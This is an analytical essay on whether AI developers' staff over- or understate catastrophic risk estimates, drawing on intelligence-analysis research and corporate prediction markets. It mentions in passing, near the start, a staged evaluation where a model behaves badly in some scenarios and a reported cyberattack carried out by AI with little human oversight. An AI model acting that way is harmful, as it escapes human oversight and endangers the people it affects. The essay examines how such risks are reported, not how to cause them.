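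Researchers can gain attention from alarming results without falsifying anything. If a team puts a model through 50 staged situations and it behaves badly in three, a paper about those three will get much more attention than one about the other 47. Readers who never hear of the 47 can't tell whether the model failed 6% of the time or every time. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports a harsher charge. After Anthropic described a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear. Exaggerating a demonstration is riskier than exaggerating a personal probability, because outsiders can sometimes repeat the demonstration. Companies also suppress some alarming results, as Google DeepMind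 reportedly did with a paper that made its own model look bad.

Staff may also want the approval of colleagues and funders who already think the risk is high. Yes-men overstate when their supervisor's estimate is higher than their own, and people hoping for a grant could do the same. Parker Thayer, a researcher quoted by Ough, found that "AI doomers" had amplified Coxon's post in its first minutes, and argued that they share funding networks with the AI companies. One funder he named distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and another receives money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men have invested in Anthropic.

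Thayer's findings would also make sense if people who sincerely fear AI fund, hire and follow one another. And Coxon's criticism was an odd way to promote these investors' interests. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly" while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and dozens of members of Congress then called for action.

Publicity after leaving an AI developer could lead to a book, a media career or a policy job. Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page paper on superintelligence within about two months of being fired by OpenAI, and Platformer recommended it over the open letter that other insiders released the same day. But few people who leave become famous, and some give up a lot of money. Suppose a public warning has a one-in-20 chance of leading to a career worth an extra $5 million. The expected gain would be $250,000, far less than the nearly $2 million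 Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk.

Someone who has already decided to leave will lose the money whatever estimate they give, and "more than 50%" makes a better headline than "about 5%". Publicity may therefore affect how people word their warnings more than whether they resign, and it could explain part of the gap between the high estimates from people who left and the lower ones from staff who stayed. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but no evidence that his estimate of 70% was right.

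### Danger as advertising

Companies may also gain by presenting their products as powerful enough to be dangerous. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the warnings "clearly incredible marketing". He compared them to telling people a bomb was about to fall on them, then adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). OpenAI sells a competing product, and Altman has issued warnings himself.

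Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls the practice "doom trolling". West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) reprints long passages from his article in The New York Times. He suggests that companies may want their technology to look powerful before they sell shares, or to attract engineers from a culture that already fears AI. If the recruiting works, the company can get high estimates from its staff without anyone exaggerating.

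In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport argues that a company that believed its own warnings would stop building AI at once and try to stop everyone else, and that a company that doesn't believe them is frightening millions of people for money. The Decoder reported that LeCun has likewise accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of intellectual dishonesty for building the technology he warns about.

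A company could sincerely warn of catastrophe and still keep building AI. It might put the chance of catastrophe at 12% if it continues and 13% if it quits and leaves the field to less careful rivals. However, nobody can check the one-point difference, and a company that wants to continue has a strong motive to believe in it. Newport's argument therefore doesn't show that the warnings are insincere, but it does identify the belief that most needs outside scrutiny, which is that quitting would make catastrophe more likely.

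The warnings have also hurt developers' business. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos in April prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. In June, the US government blocked foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. LeCun, a critic of Anthropic's warnings, compared the block to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026) reported that the British government began to examine the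 consequences of losing access to American models. Foreign customers who lost access may well look for other suppliers.

Some investors think warnings about AI risk are bad for business. Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei was turning the public against AI, which has fed opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that people distrust the industry mainly because it has not delivered the benefits it promised. If Baker is right, the warnings hurt the industry, though they could still help one company if its rivals suffer more.

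Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence of what the company believes, because lawyers who fear shareholder lawsuits have a reason to list every danger they can think of, but no similar reason to say how likely each one is. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

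Altman's joke about the bomb shelter suggests that advertising can't explain every high risk estimate. A seller of bomb shelters wants customers to believe that bombs are dangerous and that the shelter works. An AI company may likewise benefit from a high estimate of what AI could do and a low estimate of the harm its own product will do with safeguards on. The marketing motive therefore gives employees no reason to overstate the risk from a model that is about to go on sale.

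### Rules that burden rivals

"Regulatory capture" means that a company gets the government to regulate in its favour. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Two years earlier, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying". He feared that "a small number of companies will control AI" (Tech Newsday, 2023, *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*).

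Suppose a law requires safety tests that cost every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in August, so the tests would cost it about 0.03% of revenue. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would have to spend 40%. An alarming estimate that helped to pass the law would be worth a good deal to Anthropic, even if the law also slowed it down a little.

Anthropic's leaders reject the charge. Amodei says the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. Kahn reports that many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt developers with low revenue or small training budgets. The start-up in the example might therefore pay nothing. The Decoder reports in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* that co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said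 Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* offers another reply, that a sophisticated strategy would hardly make an enemy of the federal government. Relations did get worse, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. But that dispute was over the company's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic's warnings have hurt it. Making an enemy of the government also doesn't rule out a selfish motive, because a company can pursue a selfish strategy badly.

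The charge is harder to dismiss for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter defending them, and OpenAI added its name later. Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Anthropic did not sign. Amodei said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on such models, but he wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's output). He cited authoritarian governments and the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks, but a crackdown would also protect Anthropic's product from cheap imitation.

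Other companies' positions fit their interests just as well. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists several from the same week. Nvidia, which sells chips to almost everyone, argued for open models, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for spreading access widely. If nearly every company's position suits its business, a good fit is little help in judging who is sincere. Founders' beliefs about how dangerous AI is may have shaped whether their companies keep models closed or give them away.

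The company receives these gains, and little of the money reaches an employee who answers a survey. Congress is unlikely to pass a law because one more researcher said 20% instead of 10%. If capture affects estimates, it is probably through managers who welcome alarming talk.

### Worried people choose safety jobs

Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone is more likely to apply for a job preventing it than someone who thinks the chance is 0.1%. A safety team would therefore give high estimates even if every member were honest and nobody rewarded alarm, so high estimates alone do not show that anyone is exaggerating. A poll of only that team would overstate the average estimate across the company. Resignations by worried staff lower that average.

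Several kinds of data could distinguish selection from deliberate overstatement. If selection explains the high estimates, safety staff should have given high estimates before they applied, and their public and private figures should match. If staff overstate, their public figures should be higher than their private ones, or should rise when a budget is at stake. If both figures rise after people join, they may have seen worrying evidence or adopted their colleagues' views. Comparing staff who saw the evidence with others on the same team who did not would help distinguish these two explanations.

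A company could test for overstatement by asking its safety staff for a risk estimate and telling a random half that the answers will help set next year's budget. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the company would need about 140 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of five points. Interviews with a few prominent insiders can't replace this test, because people who exaggerate for gain and people who are sincerely alarmed would say much the same things.

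### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so and 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios.

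Critics were suspicious of the signers. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that others suspected large companies of trying to keep out competitors. The signers' statement says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company might prefer everyone to slow down and still lose badly if it slows down first.

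The statement's wording suggests that its signers were not overstating the risk, since it gives no probability and does not mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called it "softpedaling". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought Soares too harsh but agreed that the text is milder than the situation deserves. He defended it by arguing that a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. A joint statement can include only what its least worried signers will accept, so this one probably understates what many of the others believe.

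A signature is weak evidence of the signer's estimate, because people with very different views signed. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, one Anthropic researcher writes that the current pace of development is not yet dangerous, while a manager there calls the race to build AI smarter than people "insane and suicidal". The company's chief executive signed, and so did Coxon, who less than six weeks later resigned and accused him and the company of gambling with people's lives.

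A signature is even weaker evidence of worry when the employer approves. Suppose that a tenth of the staff at each of two companies are worried. At the first, the chief executive has signed, and 20% of worried employees and 5% of the others sign too, so about 31% of the employees who sign are worried. At the second, the chief executive mocks such warnings, and the rates fall to 8% and 0.5%, so 64% of those who sign are worried. Meta comes closest to the second case. On the day its chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg said that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Each of the 62 Meta employees' signatures on the first day's list may therefore be stronger evidence of worry than each of the 533 from Anthropic.

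thezvi also quotes a count of signers as a share of each company's staff, using employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The ranking fits the marketing theory, since Anthropic was about to sell shares. It fits equally well with a selection effect, because people worried about AI have long preferred to work at Anthropic. It would also fit if employees there like to agree with their chief executive. Even at Anthropic, about 90% of employees had not signed. Some may never have seen the statement, but strong pressure to sign still seems unlikely given that figure.

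Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names, including some at Anthropic and OpenAI. They may have worried more about online abuse or future employers than about their managers. Still, nearly a quarter preferred not to be identified with a mild statement, which suggests that many AI staff do not expect to gain from sounding alarmed.

The statement placed almost no burden on the companies at first, because it delayed no launch. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Politicians can still use such language against the companies. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies themselves to work together to pace development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September.

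### High in general, low for the next launch

A staff member whose internal estimate delayed a particular launch would irritate colleagues and get none of the attention that a public warning attracts. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 5% at a company that earns $65 billion a year. A two-week delay would cost the company about $125 million, and its rivals would lose nothing. Colleagues would know whose estimate caused the delay, while the public might never hear of it.

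The same person may therefore have reasons to err in both directions. An employee might believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade and a 1% chance that next month's release causes one. If wanting the listener's approval shifts each answer by up to three percentage points, the employee tells a journalist 13% and the launch committee zero. The committee decides on the second number, so the two errors do not cancel. Confidentiality rules also make the general figure easier to make public than the one for the release. Platformer complained in 2024 that insiders' open letters contained surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice.

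The evidence for this double pressure is uneven. There is fairly strong evidence that the leading companies tolerate high general estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, their leaders give similar warnings, and Evan Hubinger faced no reported penalty for his estimate of above 10%. It is unknown whether the companies reward such estimates with money or promotion. The argument that staff gain from giving low estimates for a launch rests mainly on theory, on other industries and on a few disputed dismissals.

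There are also counterexamples. OpenAI gave its unreleased Astra model the highest cybersecurity rating in its own framework, and in August it disclosed that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks, with some of its largest runs still on hold, as Kahn reports. Anthropic raised some of its own risk grades the same month. Both companies, though, were responding to incidents or test results that would have been hard to deny. An employee with only a private judgment that a launch is too risky has much less evidence to point to.

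## What has intelligence analysis learned about stating probabilities under pressure?

Employees of AI developers who can base a risk estimate only on their own judgment are in much the same position as intelligence analysts, who must often tell senior officials how likely something is when no test can settle the matter and the officials would prefer a different answer. Governments have employed intelligence analysts for decades, and researchers have compared thousands of their forecasts with what happened.

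### A phrase that meant both 20% and 80%

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told the government that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian on the board that had agreed the wording, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for the CIA's in-house journal. When a State Department official asked him what odds the board had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

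The board had agreed on a phrase but not on how likely an attack was. No attack came in 1951, an outcome four times as likely under the 20% estimate as under the 80% one. But the document contained neither number, so nobody could say whose estimate had been more accurate.

Kent proposed that analysts use five terms, each with a stated range of odds. Some colleagues liked the idea, some laughed at it, and some fought it. The opponents, whom Kent called "poets", thought that numbers gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Rank was also an obstacle, because the heads of agencies rewrote sentences at the final meeting and no junior drafter could tell the director of the CIA that his wording broke the rules.

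For a long time, Kent failed to persuade US intelligence agencies to state probabilities as numbers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, but by 2015 its guidance told analysts not to use them. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of US intelligence report, explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about estimates of extinction risk.

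Vague words also protect the people who write them. An analyst who wrote that an attack was a "serious possibility" can claim foresight if it happens and point to the word "possibility" if it doesn't. Researchers call this elastic redefinition. Kent thought writers, consciously or not, looked for phrases that sounded definite but freed them of responsibility for the claim.

Vague wording that protects the writer can seriously mislead the reader. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They reported to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", as Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. The general who wrote that phrase meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion,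 which failed.

Analysts cannot honestly put odds on some questions, but Kent wrote that they could hardly ever say so. Officials would ask what they were being paid for, or threaten to take the question to someone who knew less. For these cases he reserved the word "possible" on its own, meaning only that something was neither certain nor impossible. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in a model means "possible" in this sense, so it alerts readers to prepare without giving them odds.

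### A scale that stops at 1%

US agencies eventually adopted a scale much like Kent's. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires analysts to choose from a fixed set of terms when they express a likelihood in words.

| Directive 203 | Range | Nearest term on Kent's scale | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
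| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

The directive has no term for a probability below 1%. That rarely matters for a coup or an election, but many catastrophic risks are less likely than that. In the earlier cost-benefit example, the probability of catastrophe had to be below one in 10,000 to justify a release. An analyst who called such a risk "remote" would be stating a probability of at least 1%, which is at least 100 times too high. An AI developer that borrowed the scale would need several more terms at the bottom, such as one for 0.1% to 1% and another for 0.01% to 0.1%.

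Anthropic's grades of "very low" and "low" can describe tiny probabilities, but they have no published ranges, so a move from one to the other could mean a rise from 0.9% to 1.1% or from 0.01% to 5%. Kent also noticed that "improbable", the correct word for a 30% chance, makes a terrible outcome sound like something to ignore, even though a 30% chance of it is very important.

Directive 203 also separates likelihood, the chance that something happens, from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. Analysts may not put both in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. Anthropic combined the two in August when it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty.

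Doubt about the original argument can be a sound reason to raise a probability. Suppose an evaluator was sure that a risk was 0.1%, and an unexpected incident now leaves a 10% chance that the company has misunderstood the danger and the risk is 5%. The new estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, six times the old one, even if the original argument still looks most likely to be right. Readers could follow the change if the company published both figures and the reason for the doubt.

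A fixed scale works only if readers know it. David Wark surveyed intelligence staff for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's essay, and found that they generally agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed a lot about other words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from what people already took the words to mean. Readers understood these scales better than the official American and British ones. A developer could do the same by asking its board members what percentage they attach to "low" before it next uses the word with them.

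### How accurate analysts are

The best test of analysts' working forecasts is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), a study of reports that 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote between 2005 and 2011. Most forecasts in the internal drafts had numerical probabilities, but the unit removed these before sending out the finished reports. Two experts from outside the unit checked what had happened. After excluding forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few others, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 to score.

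The analysts' forecasts were very accurate. About 94% were on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better). Someone who always forecast the rate at which such events happened would have scored 0.24.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence: their probabilities were too close to 50%. The correction that best fitted the data changed a 75% forecast to about 92% and a 10% forecast to about 0.8%. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. A later study by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found them well calibrated but underconfident.

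For an unlikely event, underconfidence means overstating the risk, so analysts under pressure don't always understate danger. The unit's scale probably explains some of the overstatement, because it had no step between 0 and 10%. An analyst who put the probability at 3% had to report either 0 or 10%. Without finer steps, the study can't show whether analysts can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one.

Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their work to sceptical managers, colleagues and clients across the government. An analyst who does not know which answer all these readers want cannot bias an estimate towards it. An AI evaluator usually knows that readers want an answer that allows the launch, because the launch date is already set.

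Another large study found the opposite bias, overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. Most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

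The officials answered quickly, alone and from memory, whereas the Canadian forecasts went through research, argument and a manager's review. Friedman suggests that an organisation may curb its members' natural overconfidence, or even overcorrect for it. A questionnaire that 16 AI researchers fill in between other tasks looks more like his surveys than the Canadian reports. If the same bias applies, the researchers' lowest estimates are probably too low even when nobody has a reason to distort them.

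The wording of a question also affects the estimates people give. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that a statement was true and others for the chance that its opposite was true. The two averages should have added up to 100%, but over 280 questions they came to 110%, because people tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question proposed. A developer could correct for this by asking half its staff how likely a safeguard is to hold and the other half how likely it is to fail.

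### What numbers add

Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when vague words replace numbers. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on world events, rounded each to the middle of the probability range covered by a verbal label, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

| Bands | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, with Directive 203's ranges | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
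| Seven of equal width | 1.9% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Three, as in low, medium and high confidence | 11.8% worse | 236.1% worse |
| Two, as in "we judge" or its opposite | 31.4% worse | 562.0% worse |

Rounding forecasts to Directive 203's bands reduces most forecasters' accuracy very little. Coarser bands reduce it more, especially for superforecasters, who often give probabilities near 0 or 100% and are usually right to do so. On a scale with three equal bands, forecasts of 1% and 30% both become 16.7%. A few unusually large losses raise the superforecasters' average loss, but even on the median question the three-band scale made their scores 54.7% worse.

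The tournament's forecasts covered an average of only 76 days, and ordinary accuracy scores change little when small probabilities are misstated. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, rounding the forecast to 3% worsens the expected Brier score by about 4% but triples the estimated expected loss. The small loss of accuracy from using Directive 203's bands in the tournament is therefore no evidence that they suit catastrophic risk.

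Opponents of numerical probabilities feared that numbers would make officials reckless by making guesses look scientific. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this by giving people hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, and describing the odds in words to some and in percentages to others. Percentages did not make officials more willing to act in either of two groups. In the first group, of 199 officials, those given percentages supported the rescue less than those given words (an average of 4.52 against 5.33 on a seven-point scale) and supported waiting for more information more (4.11 against 3.14). In the second, of 208 officials who considered three kinds of mission, percentages made no clear difference to support.

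Officials who estimated probabilities in percentages scored 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap, and the better half showed no significant difference. If a developer follows METR's advice and lets staff write any percentage, some of them may make more extreme errors. The developer could limit these errors by giving everyone practice questions first.

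### Blame for silence and blame for warning

An analyst who warns of an attack that never comes has raised a false alarm, and one who stays silent before an attack has missed it. Let *F* be the blame for a false alarm and *M* the blame for a miss. If the analyst believes that the chance of an attack is *p*, warning brings expected blame of (1 − *p*)*F* and silence brings *pM*. Warning is the safer choice when

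*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

After a disastrous miss, the analyst's penalty for another miss (*M*) might be nine times the penalty for a false alarm (*F*), so the analyst warns whenever the chance of the event is above 10%. After an embarrassing false alarm, the two penalties might be equal, so the analyst warns only when the chance is above 50%.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated analyst assesses 100 situations, giving 20 of them a 30% chance of an attack and the other 80 a 5% chance. Ten attacks follow, six from the first group and four from the second. If the analyst warns whenever the chance is at least 10%, they issue 20 warnings, catch six attacks and miss four. If the threshold is 50% instead, the analyst has the same knowledge but never warns and misses all ten.

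In 2011, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers described "accountability ping-pong", in which, as Mandel and Barnes summarise it, intelligence agencies keep changing which error they will tolerate in order to get it right this time. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In 2001 the agencies failed to prevent the September 11 attacks, and critics said they had not put the evidence together. A year later they warned of Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Mandel and Barnes argue that a scorecard covering many forecasts could reduce these swings, because managers would no longer judge analysts by the latest scandal.

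Intelligence agencies have seldom kept scorecards of their analysts' probability estimates. According to Friedman, American agencies have traditionally resisted doing so because the results might expose analysts to excessive criticism. Without a scorecard, an analyst who gave a 30% chance to an attack that didn't happen can't show that the figure was reasonable.

At an AI developer, the blame for a miss, *M*, depends on how bad the harm is. Staff who overlook a hacking incident can expect hard questions. Nobody would be left to blame them for overlooking an extinction, so *M* is zero and silence is always safer for their careers. A successful warning is also hard to recognise. If a company delays a launch, fixes the model and then has no disaster, its managers can't easily tell whether the employee prevented a catastrophe or caused a needless two-week delay.

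### The Iraq estimate

In October 2002, US agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded the following March, and inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The report introduced several of its main claims with "we judge" or "we assess". Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out that these phrases convey little more than that the writer thinks a claim is probably true. National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, lists the report among those that used confidence levels without explaining them.

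At least three things could have produced such an error. Officials may have told analysts what to write. Analysts may have kept their doubts to themselves. Or they may have believed what they wrote, because everyone around them started from the same assumption.

The official inquiries into intelligence on Iraq's weapons mostly blamed shared assumptions. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials had tried to pressure analysts into changing their judgments, and it criticised the agencies for groupthink. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb also found in 2005 that political pressure had not altered the judgments, but it said that analysts worked in a climate that did not encourage them to doubt the accepted view. In Britain, the Butler review found no deliberate distortion, though it concluded that the government's public case had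 relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified.

These findings are stronger evidence about orders than about self-censorship. An order leaves a memo or a witness, but if an analyst softened a sentence in advance, investigators would probably learn of it only if the analyst admitted it. Three Democratic senators on the committee disputed its conclusion about pressure. They cited the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation, who had said that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in a 32-year career. However, intelligence services in France and Germany also suspected that Iraq had such weapons, and American political pressure can't easily explain their suspicion, since both governments opposed the war.

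Private estimates could have helped to distinguish between self-censorship, a shared assumption and an order to change the judgment. If each analyst had sealed a probability before drafting began, self-censorship would have produced a gap between the sealed figures and the published judgment. Under a shared assumption, the sealed figures would have been just as wrong as the report. An order would also have produced a gap, but someone would have remembered receiving it. An AI developer could collect sealed estimates before each risk report with almost no effort.

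Some of the doubters put their views on record. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed, and the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the wider claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The tubes turned out to be for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that analysts focused too much on the chance that one theory was true, and should have divided the probability among centrifuges, rockets and other uses.

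The classified report included these dissents, but the public version left out many of the caveats and the names of the agencies that disagreed. The dissenters were right about the tubes but did not change the decision. They could at least disagree without defying their own managers, because the Energy and State departments do not answer to the CIA. At an AI company, everyone who assesses a model ultimately answers to the same chief executive.

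### Do the safeguards work?

Congress responded to September 11 and the Iraq report with a 2004 law requiring reviews of the quality of analysis, and Directive 203 sets the standards for those reviews. Under the directive, analysts must not let a policy preference influence their judgments. They must consider alternative explanations, say when a judgment has changed, and not avoid hard judgments just because they might be wrong. They must also tell readers when agencies differ significantly.

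An analyst who suspects political bias can go to ODNI's Analytic Ombuds, a senior official who holds no other post there and can open an inquiry. Staff of other agencies must first exhaust their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those procedures would not protect confidentiality. The ombuds reports to a deputy of the Director of National Intelligence, and so is independent of the analyst's managers but not of the intelligence leadership.

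There is little evidence that these safeguards improve estimates. According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Marcoci and colleagues found that single raters did not apply the standards consistently, and that it took a group of at least three to grade a report reliably. No public study appears to have tested whether the ombuds makes analysts more candid. A low number of complaints would not settle the question, because politicisation could be rare or analysts could be afraid to report it.

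The 2004 law also required agencies to use structured techniques, such as listing rival explanations in a table and checking each piece of evidence against them. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) criticize agencies for adopting these techniques because they seemed sensible, without testing them properly. In one experiment, analysts who were taught the table method and used it gave less coherent probabilities than colleagues without the training.

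Simple feedback has better support. Friedman showed some officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, and their average Brier score improved from 0.291 to 0.274. Almost all the gain came from less extreme answers. The same explanation would have made the Canadian analysts less accurate, since their answers were already too close to 50%. Mandel and Tetlock warn that one-sided lectures against overconfidence may replace it with underconfidence.

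The direction of error matters a good deal when staff estimate rare dangers. An employee who becomes "less certain" that a model is safe may raise their risk estimate from 1% to 5%, a fivefold increase. A developer should therefore find out which way its staff err before trying to correct them.

### Where the comparison fails

Intelligence analysts have careers to protect, but they have no financial stake in the events they forecast. A Canadian analyst who put the chance of a war at 10% lost no money if the government acted on that estimate. An employee who holds shares in an AI developer may lose money if a high risk estimate delays a launch. Analysts also study what other governments might do, whereas AI staff often judge a product that they or their friends built.

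The other difference is that many intelligence forecasts can be checked against events. Of the 1,943 numerical forecasts in the Canadian reports, 1,562 had a clear outcome, mostly within about a year. The analysts knew that their readers would soon see whether a government had fallen or a war had begun. That prospect may have kept them careful even though nobody was tracking their accuracy. AI staff can expect a similar check on a forecast that a safeguard will fail by June, but not on a forecast that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

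## Do employees forecast honestly in company prediction markets?

A company can give its staff regular feedback on their forecasts by running an internal prediction market, where employees trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays one unit of play money if a product launches by 30 June and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 0.70, the company reads that as a 70% chance. Bo Cowgill, who helped start Google's first market, wrote in a post quoted in IFTF's *Google aggregates knowledge internally as well* that events priced at 10 cents should happen about 10% of the time.

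Suppose a contract pays 1 if a product launches on time, and it trades at 0.70. An employee who thinks the chance is 40% can expect to gain 0.30 by selling it. Buying it to please the boss would mean an expected loss of 0.30. In the earlier model of shading, the market raises *a*, the harm an employee suffers from misreporting, and anonymity lowers *b*, the harm from displeasing people who want to launch. Search Engine Journal reported that Google let employees trade anonymously because it believed this removed any reason to lie or flatter.

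The market price can differ from employees' average estimate. Suppose 100 employees each stake one unit on the side they think is too cheap, and the price settles at 0.10. Every yes contract needs a matching no contract, so ten employees must have bet on yes and 90 on no. Ten units buy 100 yes contracts at 0.10, and 90 units buy 100 no contracts at 0.90. The 90 may put the probability anywhere from 0% to 10%, and the ten anywhere from 10% to 100%, so the average estimate could be as low as 1% or as high as 19%. Companies judge a market by comparing its past prices with what happened.

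### How accurate the markets were

The most detailed comparison is *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which covers Google, Ford and an unnamed company, Firm X. In an earlier draft with the same title, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) identify Firm X as Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and building materials. Cowgill had worked at Google and helped create its market, so he was not a disinterested judge of it.

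Google invited all its employees to forecast whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, and 1,465 people traded between April 2005 and September 2007. Prizes came to between $25 and $100 per active trader each quarter. At Ford, 902 employees in marketing, engineering and design traded in 2010, with a few $100 gift certificates as prizes. They forecast weekly car sales and whether focus groups would like proposed features. Koch chose 58 employees to forecast economic and political events, and 57 took part. It gave no prizes but publicised the names of the best traders.

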